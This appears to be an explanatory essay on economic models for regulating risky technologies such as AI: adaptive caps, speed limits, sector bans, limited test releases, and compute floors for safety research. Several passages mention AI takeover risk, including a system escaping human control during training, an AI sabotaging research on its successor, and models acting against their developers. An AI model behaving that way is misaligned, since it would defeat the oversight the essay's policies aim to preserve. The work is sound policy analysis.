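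A company that reaches level 4 might instead ask for a higher cap and point out that nothing has gone wrong. It might have found strong evidence of safety, learned nothing, or become just confident enough to satisfy its own standards. The regulator can't tell which, so it should keep the cap where it is until the regulator's own evidence improves.

A promise to reward the developer for reaching the cap would be harder to keep. By level 2, the regulator would want to cancel the reward, because a developer that had found bad news would be more likely to stop without it. A developer that foresaw this would not believe the promise. The adaptive limit is time-consistent (Theorem 3), meaning that the regulator will still want to follow it when the time comes. If the number of possible levels is finite, it is the only time-consistent rule with the highest possible guarantee.

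The theorem offers limited reassurance, because it requires only that no other rule would be at least as good in every remaining case and better in some. A regulator convinced that the developer would have found any danger by now could still reasonably lift the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that the limit also passes a stricter test, in which the regulator recalculates the worst case at every step. But both tests assume that the regulator still cares about society's payoff, which may not hold for a government desperate for economic growth.

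### If the regulator is willing to use probabilities

A regulator might reject worst-case reasoning and assign probabilities to what the developer could learn and want. For a simple family of learning patterns and preferences, Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator would still choose a hard limit if its beliefs gave some weight to a wide enough range of possibilities and if the technology could go far enough.

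In their numerical example, unlimited consumption is worth only 1 more than today's consumption. If the technology has an even chance of being safe, society can therefore gain at most 0.5 on average, and only if the developer knows from the start whether it is safe. A weakly optimistic developer with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.4 could bring the expected payoff down to −134 by the time development reaches level 20. A 1 percent chance of this outcome would lower the average payoff by 1.3, which is more than society could gain from the best developer. If development could go to level 40, a 1 in 10,000 chance would be enough to outweigh that gain.

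Oddly, extinction weakens this argument, because it keeps the expected payoff from falling below about −3.5. If the developer knows the truth from the start in every case but the bad one, having no cap is now worse than a ban only when the bad case has a probability above about 17 percent, rather than 1 percent. A regulator with diffuse beliefs might well think the bad case that likely, but it no longer follows automatically that having no cap is worse than a ban.

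### What the guarantee does not cover

The guarantee protects the regulator against mistakes about what the developer will learn and want, but not against mistakes about the danger. In the example, someone who thinks there is a 2 percent chance of danger would set the cap at level 49, while someone who thinks it is 75 percent would set it at level 1/3.

Suppose everyone believes the chance of danger is 5 percent when the right estimate is 20 percent. The regulator sets the cap at level 19 instead of 4, and society's expected payoff falls from 1.6 to −21. That is still much better than no cap, which would let the developer go to level 38, for an expected payoff of −114. If the regulator instead thinks the chance is 50 percent, it sets the cap at level 1, and the expected payoff is 0.7.

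Applying the worst-case test to the danger as well would not solve this problem, because the regulator would assume the technology is dangerous and set the cap at zero. Minimax regret gives a less extreme answer. If the regulator knew only that the chance of danger was between 5 and 50 percent, and expected the developer always to reach the cap, it would set the cap at about level 5.3. Its regret would then be at most 4.7.

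The regulator must also be able to measure the level of development, which is much harder in practice than in a model. For instance, if it caps the computing power used to train an AI system, better algorithms might double what the developer can do with that power. A developer that appeared to be at level 4 would then be at level 8, where the expected payoff is 0. The regulator could cap several things at once, such as computing power and the number of users, and Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their results to this case for a regulator that does not learn. However, the regulator would still have to know which measures matter.

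Enforcement is another difficulty, because the model assumes an infinite penalty for exceeding the cap. In the example, a developer that was sure the technology was safe would gain 96 by secretly going from level 4 to level 100. If inspectors caught half of all violations, the fine would have to be more than 192, and it would not deter a company that couldn't pay it. The regulator therefore needs the power to stop the work, for example by closing a laboratory or shutting down computers.

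If a hard cap is politically impossible, a tax that rises steeply with the level of development is the next best option. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, among a broad class of rules, those that make the developer more cautious have better guarantees. They treat the hard cap as the extreme case of an increasingly steep tax.

To adjust the cap sensibly, the regulator also needs reliable evidence, much of which comes from the developer. Suppose the developer runs the regulator's test three times and submits a pass if any run succeeds. If the results are independent, a safe technology will pass at least once 96 percent of the time and a dangerous one 70 percent of the time. A reported pass should then raise the odds of safety only from 4 to 1 to about 5.5 to 1. A regulator that believed the test had been run only once would raise them to 8 to 1 and set the cap too high.

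The model also assumes that the developer is less cautious than society, which won't always be true. A company developing a vaccine might receive only a third of the benefit and bear half of any harm. In the example, it would stop at about level 2.7, when society would prefer level 4. The cap would not help, but a subsidy might. So a regulator needs some idea of the developer's incentives before it rules out subsidies.

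### How much innovation the limit prevents

A rule designed for the worst case might be far too strict in other cases. Koh and Sanguanmoo reply that this depends on how fast the regulator learns. If it learns quickly, it can soon lift the cap on a safe technology, so little innovation is lost. If it learns slowly, more innovation is lost, but a rule without a hard cap could be disastrous. A regulator with diffuse beliefs would therefore want a cap anyway, and the adaptive limit can't be much worse than the best rule available to it.

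The argument about fast learning is convincing. The argument about slow learning is reasonable for a regulator that knows almost nothing about the developer, but may not apply to one that knows more. If the technology can go to level 100 and the developer knows from the start whether it is safe, society's expected payoff is 80 without a cap and 3.2 with a cap at level 4. A regulator that was sure the developer knew this would give up almost all of the technology's value by imposing the cap.

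Such a regulator also would not have to be certain that the developer knows the truth to prefer having no cap. Suppose the only alternative is that the developer is weakly optimistic, in which case the expected payoff is −74 without a cap and 1.6 with one. Having no cap then has the higher expected value if the chance that the developer knows the truth is more than about one half. The cap would look better if the harm grew faster than in this example. Even so, the guarantee can mean giving up large benefits, and the loss is greatest for a safe technology whose developer already knows that it is safe.

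Koh and Sanguanmoo's results favour caps over other kinds of rule, but don't show how high a cap should be. They accept that existing limits may be too strict, as critics say of drug trials, or too lax, as critics say of AI.

### Technologies that are easy or hard to learn about

The drawbacks of an adaptive limit therefore depend heavily on how easily a regulator can learn about the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo call some technologies transparently learnable. A new drug is the clearest case, because researchers can give it to some patients and a placebo to others and compare the results. They know in advance roughly how much a trial of a given size will teach them. The regulator then mainly has to make sure it sees the same results as the company, by requiring companies to report their trials and looking for fraud.

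Other technologies are opaque, meaning that it is hard to learn whether they are safe and hard to predict what further development will show. Koh and Sanguanmoo think AI is often opaque, since it isn't clear what people will learn from the next generation of systems about whether much more powerful ones can be controlled. Engineered pathogens seem to fall in between. A laboratory can count accidents and infections among its staff, but nobody can ethically test whether a new virus would cause a pandemic.

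For an opaque technology, waiting justifies only a small increase in the cap. If a year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of danger from 10 percent to 9 percent, the regulator in the example could respond to a developer's clean record by raising the cap only from level 9 to about level 10.

The regulator would do better to look for evidence itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite computer scientists who want AI policy that "proactively helps to produce more information", and say their model could help a regulator decide which information is worth acquiring. The accuracy of a test matters a great deal. In the example, a test that is right two times in three raises the expected payoff from 1.6 to 2.4. A test that is right nine times in ten would raise it to about 13, because a pass would justify raising the cap from level 4 to level 36.

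## How fast a technology should be allowed to grow

An adaptive limit caps how far a technology may develop. A regulator may also want to control how quickly the technology reaches that limit, because some evidence of danger takes time to appear.

People can learn about a technology's dangers by waiting or by using it more widely. Suppose a medical implant starts to fail after ten years. Surgeons could fit it to ten times as many patients and still not discover the problem in the first year. Suppose instead that a drug harms one patient in 10,000 within days. A trial of 1,000 people would probably miss this, however long the researchers waited. Restricting use to a few patients for ten years would therefore reveal the implant's problem while hurting few people, but the drug's harm would probably go undetected.

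### Waiting for bad news

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that can learn by waiting whether a new technology is dangerous. Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. A disaster damages only the sectors that are using the technology, in proportion to how capable it has become, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. Society does not know whether a disaster will happen, but the chance falls with every year that passes without one. The paper also assumes that using the technology does not make a disaster come to light any sooner.

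If both technologies suit every sector equally well, a sector should switch when:

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − gO) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − gN)]

N and O are the sector's yearly outputs with the new and old technologies, and they grow at rates gN and gO. The left side is this year's gain from switching. On the right, μ is the chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket is the loss from being stuck with the new technology forever, which is the old technology's lost output plus the amount by which the damage (δ times output) exceeds what the new technology produces. Future amounts are discounted at a rate ρ.

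Adoption should be gradual because sectors differ in how much damage they might suffer, and the safest should switch first. Adoption should also typically speed up over time. The expected loss is proportional to μ, so when μ halves, society can accept roughly twice as much damage in the next sector to switch. Since μ falls by a nearly constant percentage each year, the acceptable damage rises faster and faster. However, in an appendix to the 2023 working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman show that if sectors differ in their benefits instead of their damage, learning tends to make adoption slow down over time.

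The working paper also assigns values to the model's parameters. The chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the model also covers lesser harms. If a disaster is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average. It would cause damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. The old technology grows at 2 percent a year, and the discount rate is 4 percent. The table applies the formula to these values.

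| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Sectors that should have switched, if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | The same, if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

### Why a faster technology can call for more patience

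The faster-growing of two technologies should start spreading sooner but take longer to reach everyone. The longer spread is surprising, because the faster-growing technology is also the more valuable one if it is safe.

Suppose a stuck sector loses $1 billion in the first year, and the loss grows at the same rate as the technology. Discounted at 4 percent a year, the losses have a present value of about $71 billion if the technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and $500 billion if it grows at 3.8 percent. Waiting another year gives up only that year's extra output. When most of a technology's value lies far in the future, a short delay therefore costs little compared with a permanent mistake.

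The result holds only if the damage from a disaster is large and rises with the technology's capabilities. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth would justify faster adoption if the damage didn't depend on capabilities, or in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. They think that many of the dangers people fear from AI grow with its capabilities, which seems right for cyberattacks and disinformation. Extinction is harder to classify, because it would kill the same number of people however productive the technology was, but the future lost would be richer if the economy had been growing fast.

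The choice of discount rate matters just as much. The permanent loss is so large because the discount rate, at 4 percent, is barely above the 3.8 percent growth rate. If the discount rate were 6 percent and everything else stayed the same, every sector should have switched after about 24 years with the faster technology and 31 years with the slower one, so the surprising result would disappear. I therefore take the model as a good argument for gradual adoption, but not as proof that a regulator should be stricter with whatever grows fastest.

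The model's disasters are also milder than extinction, because people survive them and can return half the affected sectors to the old technology. The society in the model is indifferent to risk, but Jones's results suggest that risk aversion could change the answer a lot.

### Taxes and bans by sector

Firms adopt a technology too early if they ignore part of the damage it might cause. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a separate tax for each sector, equal to the expected damage the firm ignores, can correct this. With the numbers above and 2.6 percent growth, a firm that ignored damage equal to its output would pay 36 percent of that output at the start, and about 6 percent after 40 years without a disaster. Such taxes can work here because the regulator and the firms hold the same beliefs about the danger, which may not be the case when a developer has private information.

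A single tax rate for all sectors usually cannot make each sector adopt a technology at the right time. Firms that would bear the least damage themselves adopt first, and a uniform tax delays adoption without changing that order. A social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that is disastrous for democracy, so it would adopt early when it ought to adopt late. If sectors would adopt in exactly the reverse of the best order, the best uniform tax would prevent any of them from adopting until a certain date and then let them all adopt at once.

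The government could instead bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and leave the others free to use it. For example, it could allow AI in translation but keep it out of virology laboratories. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some ban of this kind is better than no regulation as long as every firm ignores some of the damage, and they find that combining the ban with a tax is generally better than using either alone. But restricting where people use AI would not protect against a system that escaped human control during training.

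### Learning by use

In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2025) argues that discovering a technology's harms can require use as well as time. A new social media algorithm, for instance, might seem harmless in a short trial but change people's behaviour once it is in general use. Gans finds that learning by use generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it.

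Gans uses a model with two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 per period, a harmful technology also does damage of 4 per period, and the chance that it is harmful is 27 percent. The average payoff is then 1 − (0.27 × 4) = −0.08 per period, so a regulator that expected to learn nothing should refuse permission.

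If the regulator can withdraw the technology later, it should instead allow full use at once. This causes an average loss of 0.08 in the first period but reveals whether the technology is safe. In the second period the regulator keeps the technology only if it is safe, which gives an average gain of 0.73. The average net gain over both periods is 0.65.

If nobody can withdraw the technology, the best first step is to allow about 45 percent of full use, and the expected gain falls to 0.08. The prospect of learning still leads this pessimistic regulator to allow more use at first, but it leads an optimistic one to allow less. For example, if the chance of harm were 20 percent, a regulator that expected to learn nothing would allow full use immediately, while one that expected to learn would start with two-thirds.

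Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain-language account of the argument, describes the case for precaution as "turned on its head". That description is fair for a technology that people can withdraw, but it is a poor guide when using the technology might cause extinction, because the first clear evidence of harm could be the extinction itself. Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. He also wants governments to make laboratory tests more informative, since these may be the cheapest way to learn, and that advice suits the most dangerous technologies much better.

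### Testing on a few people first

A regulator may be able to learn a lot from a limited release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that the first users are the most informative. For illustration, suppose that the chance of learning whether an AI system is harmful is proportional to the square root of the number of users, and reaches 100 percent at a million users. A release to 10,000 people would then have a 10 percent chance of revealing whether the system is harmful, and adding another 10,000 would raise that chance only to 14 percent.

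One proposal is a two-stage rule for systems whose expected harm outweighs their expected benefit. The regulator first limits the system to a set number of test users, then uses the results to approve it for everyone or withdraw it. The proposal cites Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, which was meant to produce information about risks before any wider release.

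Guerreiro and colleagues prefer this rule, a cap on test users, to taxes because it works whatever developers believe. Developers may be more optimistic than society, and the regulator cannot see their beliefs. An optimistic developer expects to pay little for future harm, so liability does not deter it enough. Taxing optimistic developers more would solve this, but they would then pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

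When the release is irreversible, they find that testing has no value, so the regulator should allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest. This seems too strong, because they represent an irreversible release by giving the second period no weight, which rules out any benefit from learning. In Gans's model, a partial release that nobody can undo still helps the regulator decide whether to go further.

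The advice differs mainly because the models make different assumptions about how regulators learn about the risk and whether a technology can be withdrawn. Acemoglu and Lensman favour delay because they assume that evidence arrives even if nobody uses the technology, and that some adoption is permanent. Gans favours speed when evidence comes only from use and adoption can be reversed. Guerreiro and colleagues favour a small trial because they assume that a regulator can learn a lot from a few users and withdraw the system afterwards. A trial is therefore much safer for a chatbot that its developer can switch off than for published model files or an engineered virus.

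### A cap for every period

A regulator often won't know which kind of learning matters more. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both at once, and for harms that appear only after enough people have used a technology for long enough. They make the same assumptions about the developer as in their earlier model.

They propose a speed limit, a hard cap on how far the developer may scale up the technology in each period. The regulator sets and revises the caps as it does for an adaptive limit, but it must work out how fast it would itself develop the technology, as well as where it would stop. The developer again faces no tax or subsidy below the cap. The caps apply to the level reached by each date, so a developer that holds back in one period can catch up in the next.

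Suppose, as before, that the technology has an 80 percent chance of being safe. In each period, a safe technology at level l produces a benefit of l, while a dangerous one does l²/2 of harm. The highest level is 10. At the start of period two, a study will show for certain whether the technology is dangerous. If it is, the developer stops raising the level but cannot lower it. If it is safe, the developer goes to level 10 for the last two periods.

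| Level in period one | Three-period total if the study finds danger | Three-period total if the study finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −24 | 24 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 21 |

Starting slowly saves 22.5 if bad news arrives and gives up 3 in growth if it doesn't. With a 20 percent chance of danger, the slow start is better than the fast one by 2.1 on average, and it remains better as long as the chance of danger is above about 12 percent. The best cap for the first period is 1⅓. If no study were coming, the regulator would have no reason to wait and should set the cap at 4 immediately.

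### When the developer goes slower than the cap

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove (Theorem 1) that no rule has a higher worst-case guarantee than this speed limit, whatever the developer learns and however much less cautious it is than society. This includes rules that tax or pay the developer based on the whole history of development. As with the adaptive limit, the reason is that no rule can guarantee more than direct control.

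It is harder to show that the speed limit never does worse than direct control. A developer that reaches the cap in every period gives society the same result as direct control. One that goes slower might already have bad news, as with the adaptive limit, or be waiting for news that the regulator doesn't expect, even if it might seem to be wasting time.

Suppose the regulator knows nothing about the study and sets the cap at 4 for all three periods. The developer knows the study is coming and bears half of any harm. It will choose level 2⅔ in period one. If it went straight to level 4, it would gain more at first but risk being stuck there for two more periods. Holding back is worth about 0.27 to the developer and 1.6 to society.

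Society gains more than the developer when the developer holds back, because society bears all the harm and the developer bears only half. Both give up the same growth. So, as with the adaptive limit, if holding back is worthwhile for the developer, it is worthwhile for society too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove this for every period, taking into account the value of being able to stop later. A licence that lapsed if the developer didn't use it promptly would therefore be a mistake, because it would discourage the developer from holding back.

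However, a company might be slow because it can't buy enough computer chips, not because it is cautious. Society would then lose some growth for no gain in safety. The speed limit would neither cause nor fix that loss.

The speed limit is also time-consistent. If there are finitely many possible levels, it is the only time-consistent rule with the highest worst-case guarantee (Theorem 2). As with the adaptive limit, other rules with the same guarantee rely on rewards for going further, which the regulator would later want to cancel.

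### Waiting can also make the technology safer

Besides revealing whether a technology is dangerous, waiting can give people time to reduce the danger by developing vaccines, improving AI safety methods or passing laws. Koh and Sanguanmoo add this to their model by letting a dangerous technology become safe at a rate that may fall as the technology's level rises, because harms are harder to fix at a large scale. A speed limit is still the only time-consistent rule with the best guarantee, but the regulator must account for the chance of a fix when setting the caps.

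In the three-period example, suppose researchers have a 50 percent chance of fixing a dangerous technology before period two if it is at level 1, but only a 10 percent chance if it is at level 4. The average advantage of starting slowly then rises from 2.1 to about 3.5. The regulator would have to know these chances to set the right cap, and it may misjudge how they change with the level. Gan points out that stronger AI models can make safety research more productive, which is a reason to delay some of it, although waiting for those models leaves people exposed to the earlier hazards.

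### What a speed limit leaves open

The theorems do not show where the limits should be, or who should set and enforce them, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave these questions to democratic debate. They think a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not done significant harm and building them has taught people a lot. The learning is a fair reason to think a pause would have had a significant downside, but the lack of harm so far is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction.

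The model also has only one developer. In the example, society benefits when that developer stops at level 2⅔, because the whole technology then stays at that level. If a second company went to level 4, the first company's restraint would protect nobody, and the first company might not hold back at all if it expected to be overtaken.

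## Promising both low risk and short delay

A regulator can hold back its own developers only until a rival overtakes them. Proposals for slowing advanced AI therefore tend to promise both that the risk will stay below a set ceiling every month and that no stage of development will be delayed by more than a set number of months. Whether a government can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, because if that research is unproductive, keeping the risk under a strict ceiling could delay development by years.

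### Four ways to slow an AI company

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project set out four options for the US government.

| Option | Example | What the regulator must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | That nobody is training or improving a model |
| Compute floors | At least 70 percent of computing power serves customers, and at least 25 percent goes to published safety research | How companies use their computing power, and what they publish |
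| Lag on research models | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Which models do AI research, and when their training ended |
| Risk cap | Each company may create at most a 1 percent existential risk a month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

The AI Futures Project would start with the pause, which is the simplest to enforce, and move to the harder options as the government gains experience. It would use either the floors or the lag, but not both. Even a pause has loopholes, because companies could prepare training data to use afterwards and keep making existing models cheaper to run.

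Compute floors are difficult to apply because much research both improves safety and makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project would largely avoid this problem by making companies publish the code and results from the compute set aside for safety. A company that used this share to improve its models would spend its own compute on advances its competitors could copy. But companies might then keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful. The project proposes starting the floor at about 5 percent, allowing some redactions, and raising the floor once the arrangement seems to work.

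A lag on research models would delay the moment when an AI could sabotage the work that produces its successor. It would also restrain companies most when progress is fast, because a nine-month-old model is then much weaker than the newest one. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's proposal objects that it would be hard to say when training ends. That seems right, since a company can keep adjusting a model after releasing it.

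The AI Futures Project thinks a risk cap would be the best option if a government could run it competently. A company could meet the cap by using safer methods that need ten times as much computing power, or by withdrawing a model it caught misbehaving. It could also move quickly whenever it had good evidence of safety. The other options slow companies down whether or not this makes anyone safer.

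The 1 percent is only an example. The AI Futures Project imagines cutting the chance of an AI takeover from 75 percent to about 40 percent, and divides the remaining risk among three companies. These figures cover the takeoff described earlier, which would last 18 months at full speed. Spread evenly over that time, a 40 percent risk comes to about 0.95 percent a month for each company. If the rules stretched the takeoff to 30 months, keeping the same total risk would limit each company to less than 0.6 percent a month.

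### Running a model and building the next one

Gan models a company that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control. Some or all people might survive it, so the chance of extinction would be lower than the figures below.

The danger has two sources. Operating hazard is the danger of having a model in use. The longer a model runs, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Advancing hazard is the danger of building a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how much capability rises, not on how long the rise takes.

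If F is capability, v is the speed at which it rises and S is the stock of safety knowledge, the hazard rate is:

[h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S)

Here h is the operating hazard per month and k is the advancing hazard per unit of capability, both before any protection. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both hazards in the same proportion, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves them.

Adding up the hazard rate over the takeoff gives the total hazard H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Without any safety knowledge or pauses, the total is:

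H = ∫ h(F)/v dF + ∫ k(F) dF

Both integrals run from the start of the takeoff to the end. Halving the speed doubles the first term, the operating hazard, because the company spends twice as long at each level of capability. It doesn't change the second term, the advancing hazard. Suppose the operating hazard is 0.02 a month and the advancing hazard adds up to 0.36. An 18-month takeoff then has a total hazard of 0.72, or a 51 percent chance of catastrophe, and a 30-month takeoff has a total hazard of 0.96, or a 62 percent chance. Slowing down therefore raises the risk if nobody uses the extra time to make the models safer.

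In Gan's main scenario, developing at full speed leads to catastrophe 75 percent of the time. If safety research achieved nothing, compute floors that stretched the takeoff to 30 months would raise the risk to about 80 percent. A lag on research models would raise it to about 92 percent, because the lag slows development most near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

An early pause could lower the risk even if nobody learned anything from it, because the company would keep acquiring chips while it waited and then pass through the later, more dangerous stages faster. A 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points. One that began after month 13 would raise it, because the company would spend the year running a dangerous model. But Gan assumes that rushing does not make each advance more dangerous. If it does, the stockpile of chips could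 make a pause harmful. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that international agreements might lead to a very fast takeoff if they collapsed.

### Whether a regulator can keep both promises

Gan takes most of the scenario's risk figures from the AI Futures Project's example. The deadline allows every stage of development to arrive up to 12 months late, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. The ceiling on risk is a combined hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies.

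The final model's operating hazard must also be below the ceiling. Without any safety knowledge, that hazard would be 2.82 a month, which gives a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. This hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve it about 5.8 times.

At the usual 5 percent of computing power, safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard each month. Gan assumes that devoting all the computing power to it would speed up learning only 2.74 times, because half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power and the rest has diminishing returns. Each halving would then take 2.9 months. The shortest possible time to bring the final model under the ceiling is:

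ln(57) / (0.236 × a) = 17.2/a months

The 0.236 is the fastest monthly growth in safety knowledge, and a is safety productivity as a share of the scenario's value. The company has 30 months, which is the 18 it would take at full speed plus the 12 that the deadline allows. If a is below 17.2/30, or 0.57, no rule can ensure both low risk and a short delay. At half the scenario's productivity, the learning alone would take more than 34 months.

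The regulator could relax one of the promises, but it would have to relax it a lot. Doubling the permitted risk would only reduce the productivity the regulator needs from 0.57 to about 0.47. Allowing six more months of delay would help about as much.

A productivity of 0.57 may still not be enough. The calculation assumes the company spends all 30 months on safety research, which would leave no computing power for developing the final model.

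### Learn, then replay

Gan proposes a plan that works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the scenario's value. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and leaves capability unchanged. It then follows the full-speed path exactly one year late.

In the second phase, the company can devote most of its computing power to safety research because computing power doubles every six months. At each stage, the company has four times as much as it would have had at full speed, so capability research needs only 12.5 percent instead of 50, and the other 87.5 percent goes to safety. Near the end, the operating and advancing hazards together would be about 115 times the ceiling without any protection, so S must reach ln(115), or 4.74. At 0.69 of the scenario's productivity, the first 12 months contribute 1.96 and the next 18 contribute 2.78, which is just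 enough.

This plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. The chance is 2 percent if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes. The 8 percent figure is above the 4.9 percent limit from Jones's one-time gamble with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, although that limit applies to extinction.

Customers would receive nothing for 30 months, but they would lose only 13 percent of the value of five years' services, because models and computing power improve so fast that most of the value comes later. The model assumes that the company keeps doubling its computing power, which seems hard to do without customers. If the company could not add any computing power during the first year, it would need half its computing power for capability research afterwards, and the plan would require a productivity of about 0.78.

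A regulator that could rule out productivity lower than the scenario's would have an option with smaller losses. The company would spend 7.5 months learning, then devote 21 percent of its computing power to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Customers would lose about half of their services over two years, or 4.1 percent over five years. The chance of catastrophe would again be 8 percent.

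For productivities between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan neither gives a rule that works nor shows that none exists. This gap would be much wider if half of the safety knowledge no longer applied by the end of the takeoff, because the plan would then need a productivity of 1.07, while the proven minimum would fall to 0.49. A year of research on today's models is a good first step only if its lessons still apply to much stronger ones.

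### Where the numbers come from

None of these inputs was measured. The AI Futures Project offered its 75 and 40 percent as examples. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start, with no growth in computing power, would achieve the reduction, and works backwards to get 8.3 percent a month. The 0.57 is therefore a fraction of a productivity inferred from an illustrative guess, and a regulator could not look up how productive real safety research is on that scale.

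Regulators can put their own numbers into the calculation, which makes it more useful than Gan's particular answer. Gan finds that the thresholds stay at 0.57 and 0.69 if the full-speed risk is 25, 10 or 5 percent, but this is because the ceiling falls in proportion to the risk. If the full-speed risk were 25 percent and the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, the lower threshold would be about 0.35. People who are less worried about AI should therefore find it easier to believe that a government could keep both promises.

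A slower takeoff, lasting 36 months at full speed, would also lower the thresholds to 0.50 and 0.59. But learning first and then replaying would deprive customers of 43 percent of five years' services, because they would get nothing for four years.

### Pausing early or late

A month of pause gives safety research more time but leaves the current model running for another month. If m is the knowledge that a month of research adds, A is the total hazard still ahead and w is the current model's operating hazard, a short pause reduces total hazard, per month of delay, by about:

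mA − w

At the start of the takeoff, this is (0.086 × 1.386) − 0.002, or 0.117. By month 15, when the company is halfway up the capability scale, it has fallen to (0.086 × 1.04) − 0.053, or 0.036, because less danger lies ahead and the current model is much more dangerous to keep running. A pause that starts after about month 16 does more harm than good.

The AI Futures Project disagrees about timing and cares most about slowing down late in the takeoff, when going too fast is most dangerous and smarter AIs can help with safety research. Gan finds that pausing at the start is still best even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. If half of the early knowledge also becomes useless, waiting until month 9 is better, but it only lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30 percent to 27 percent.

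Those tests may understate the case for waiting. The scenario assumes that stronger AI makes capability research ten times as fast but safety research at most three times as productive. If AI helped both kinds of research equally, a later pause might look considerably better.

### Fixing the risk or fixing the compute

If safety research is less productive than expected, a risk ceiling keeps the monthly risk the same but makes the delay longer. In Gan's scenario, the delay is 12 months at the expected productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. With compute floors, the delay is a year in every case, but the risk is higher when research is less productive. Weitzman drew a similar distinction between fixing a quantity and fixing a price in his analysis of pollution.

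The table shows the chance of catastrophe when each rule uses a year of delay. Gan adjusts the hazards so that this chance is always 75 percent at full speed.

| Rule | Productivity as in the scenario | A quarter of that |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | 16.4% | 59.7% |
| Pause, with research computing power moved to safety | 20.2% | 54.2% |
| Pause, with all computing power serving customers | 62.7% | 68.6% |
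| Risk ceiling | 64.5% | 99.5% |
| Lag on research models | 68.2% | 87.1% |

The rule aimed directly at risk does so badly in this simulation because the company develops at full speed until month 13, when it reaches the ceiling, and then slows down just enough to stay there. It spends its year of delay running dangerous models at the highest risk the rule permits. Learning first meets the same ceiling and deadline but leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophe at the scenario's productivity.

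A monthly ceiling alone is therefore weak protection. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. A company eager to develop its models would have good reason to delay safety work until the ceiling required it. Gan suggests that a cap on total hazard would limit the probability directly, though it would have the same problem with the deadline. A regulator could also combine the ceiling with a minimum share for safety research from the start.

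### Choosing compute shares by regret

A regulator that cannot guarantee a level of risk could instead decide how much the public should give up and get as much safety as possible for it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) takes this approach. It caps customers' losses at 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during a full-speed takeoff, or about 2.1 months' worth. The 12-month deadline still applies.

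The regulator must choose fixed shares of computing power before it knows which of 13 descriptions of safety research is true. It chooses by minimax regret, measuring regret as extra chance of catastrophe. If customers can use all the computing power that capability research releases when the takeoff ends, this rule gives 50 percent to capability research, 14.5 percent to safety and 35.5 percent to customers. Safety's share is almost three times the usual 5 percent, and the whole increase comes out of the customers' share. The table shows how the rule performs in five of the 13 cases.

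| What is true of safety research or the danger | Chance of catastrophe at full speed | With the chosen shares | Regret, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the main scenario | 75.0% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Research is 1.5 times as productive | 51.1% | 30.7% | 0 |
| Research is a quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 0 |
| A fifth of safety computing power also advances capability | 75.0% | 58.7% | 5.4 |
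| The danger continues after the takeoff | Over 99.9% | 99.3% | 0 |

The productivity of safety research greatly affects whether the regulator can keep a ceiling, but it doesn't change the best choice here. The regulator has already fixed the sacrifice, and more safety research reduces the risk in every one of these cases, so the best choice is to do as much research as that sacrifice allows. Productivity would matter a great deal in deciding how large the sacrifice should be. Low regret doesn't mean low risk, because if research is unproductive, catastrophe is almost certain even when the regulator makes the best choice available.

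The largest regret, 5.9 points, occurs when safety research also advances capability. The takeoff then ends sooner and customers lose less, so a regulator that had known this could have required more safety research. Knowing whether safety work has this side effect would eliminate the regret, but information about whether the work is unproductive would not reduce it.

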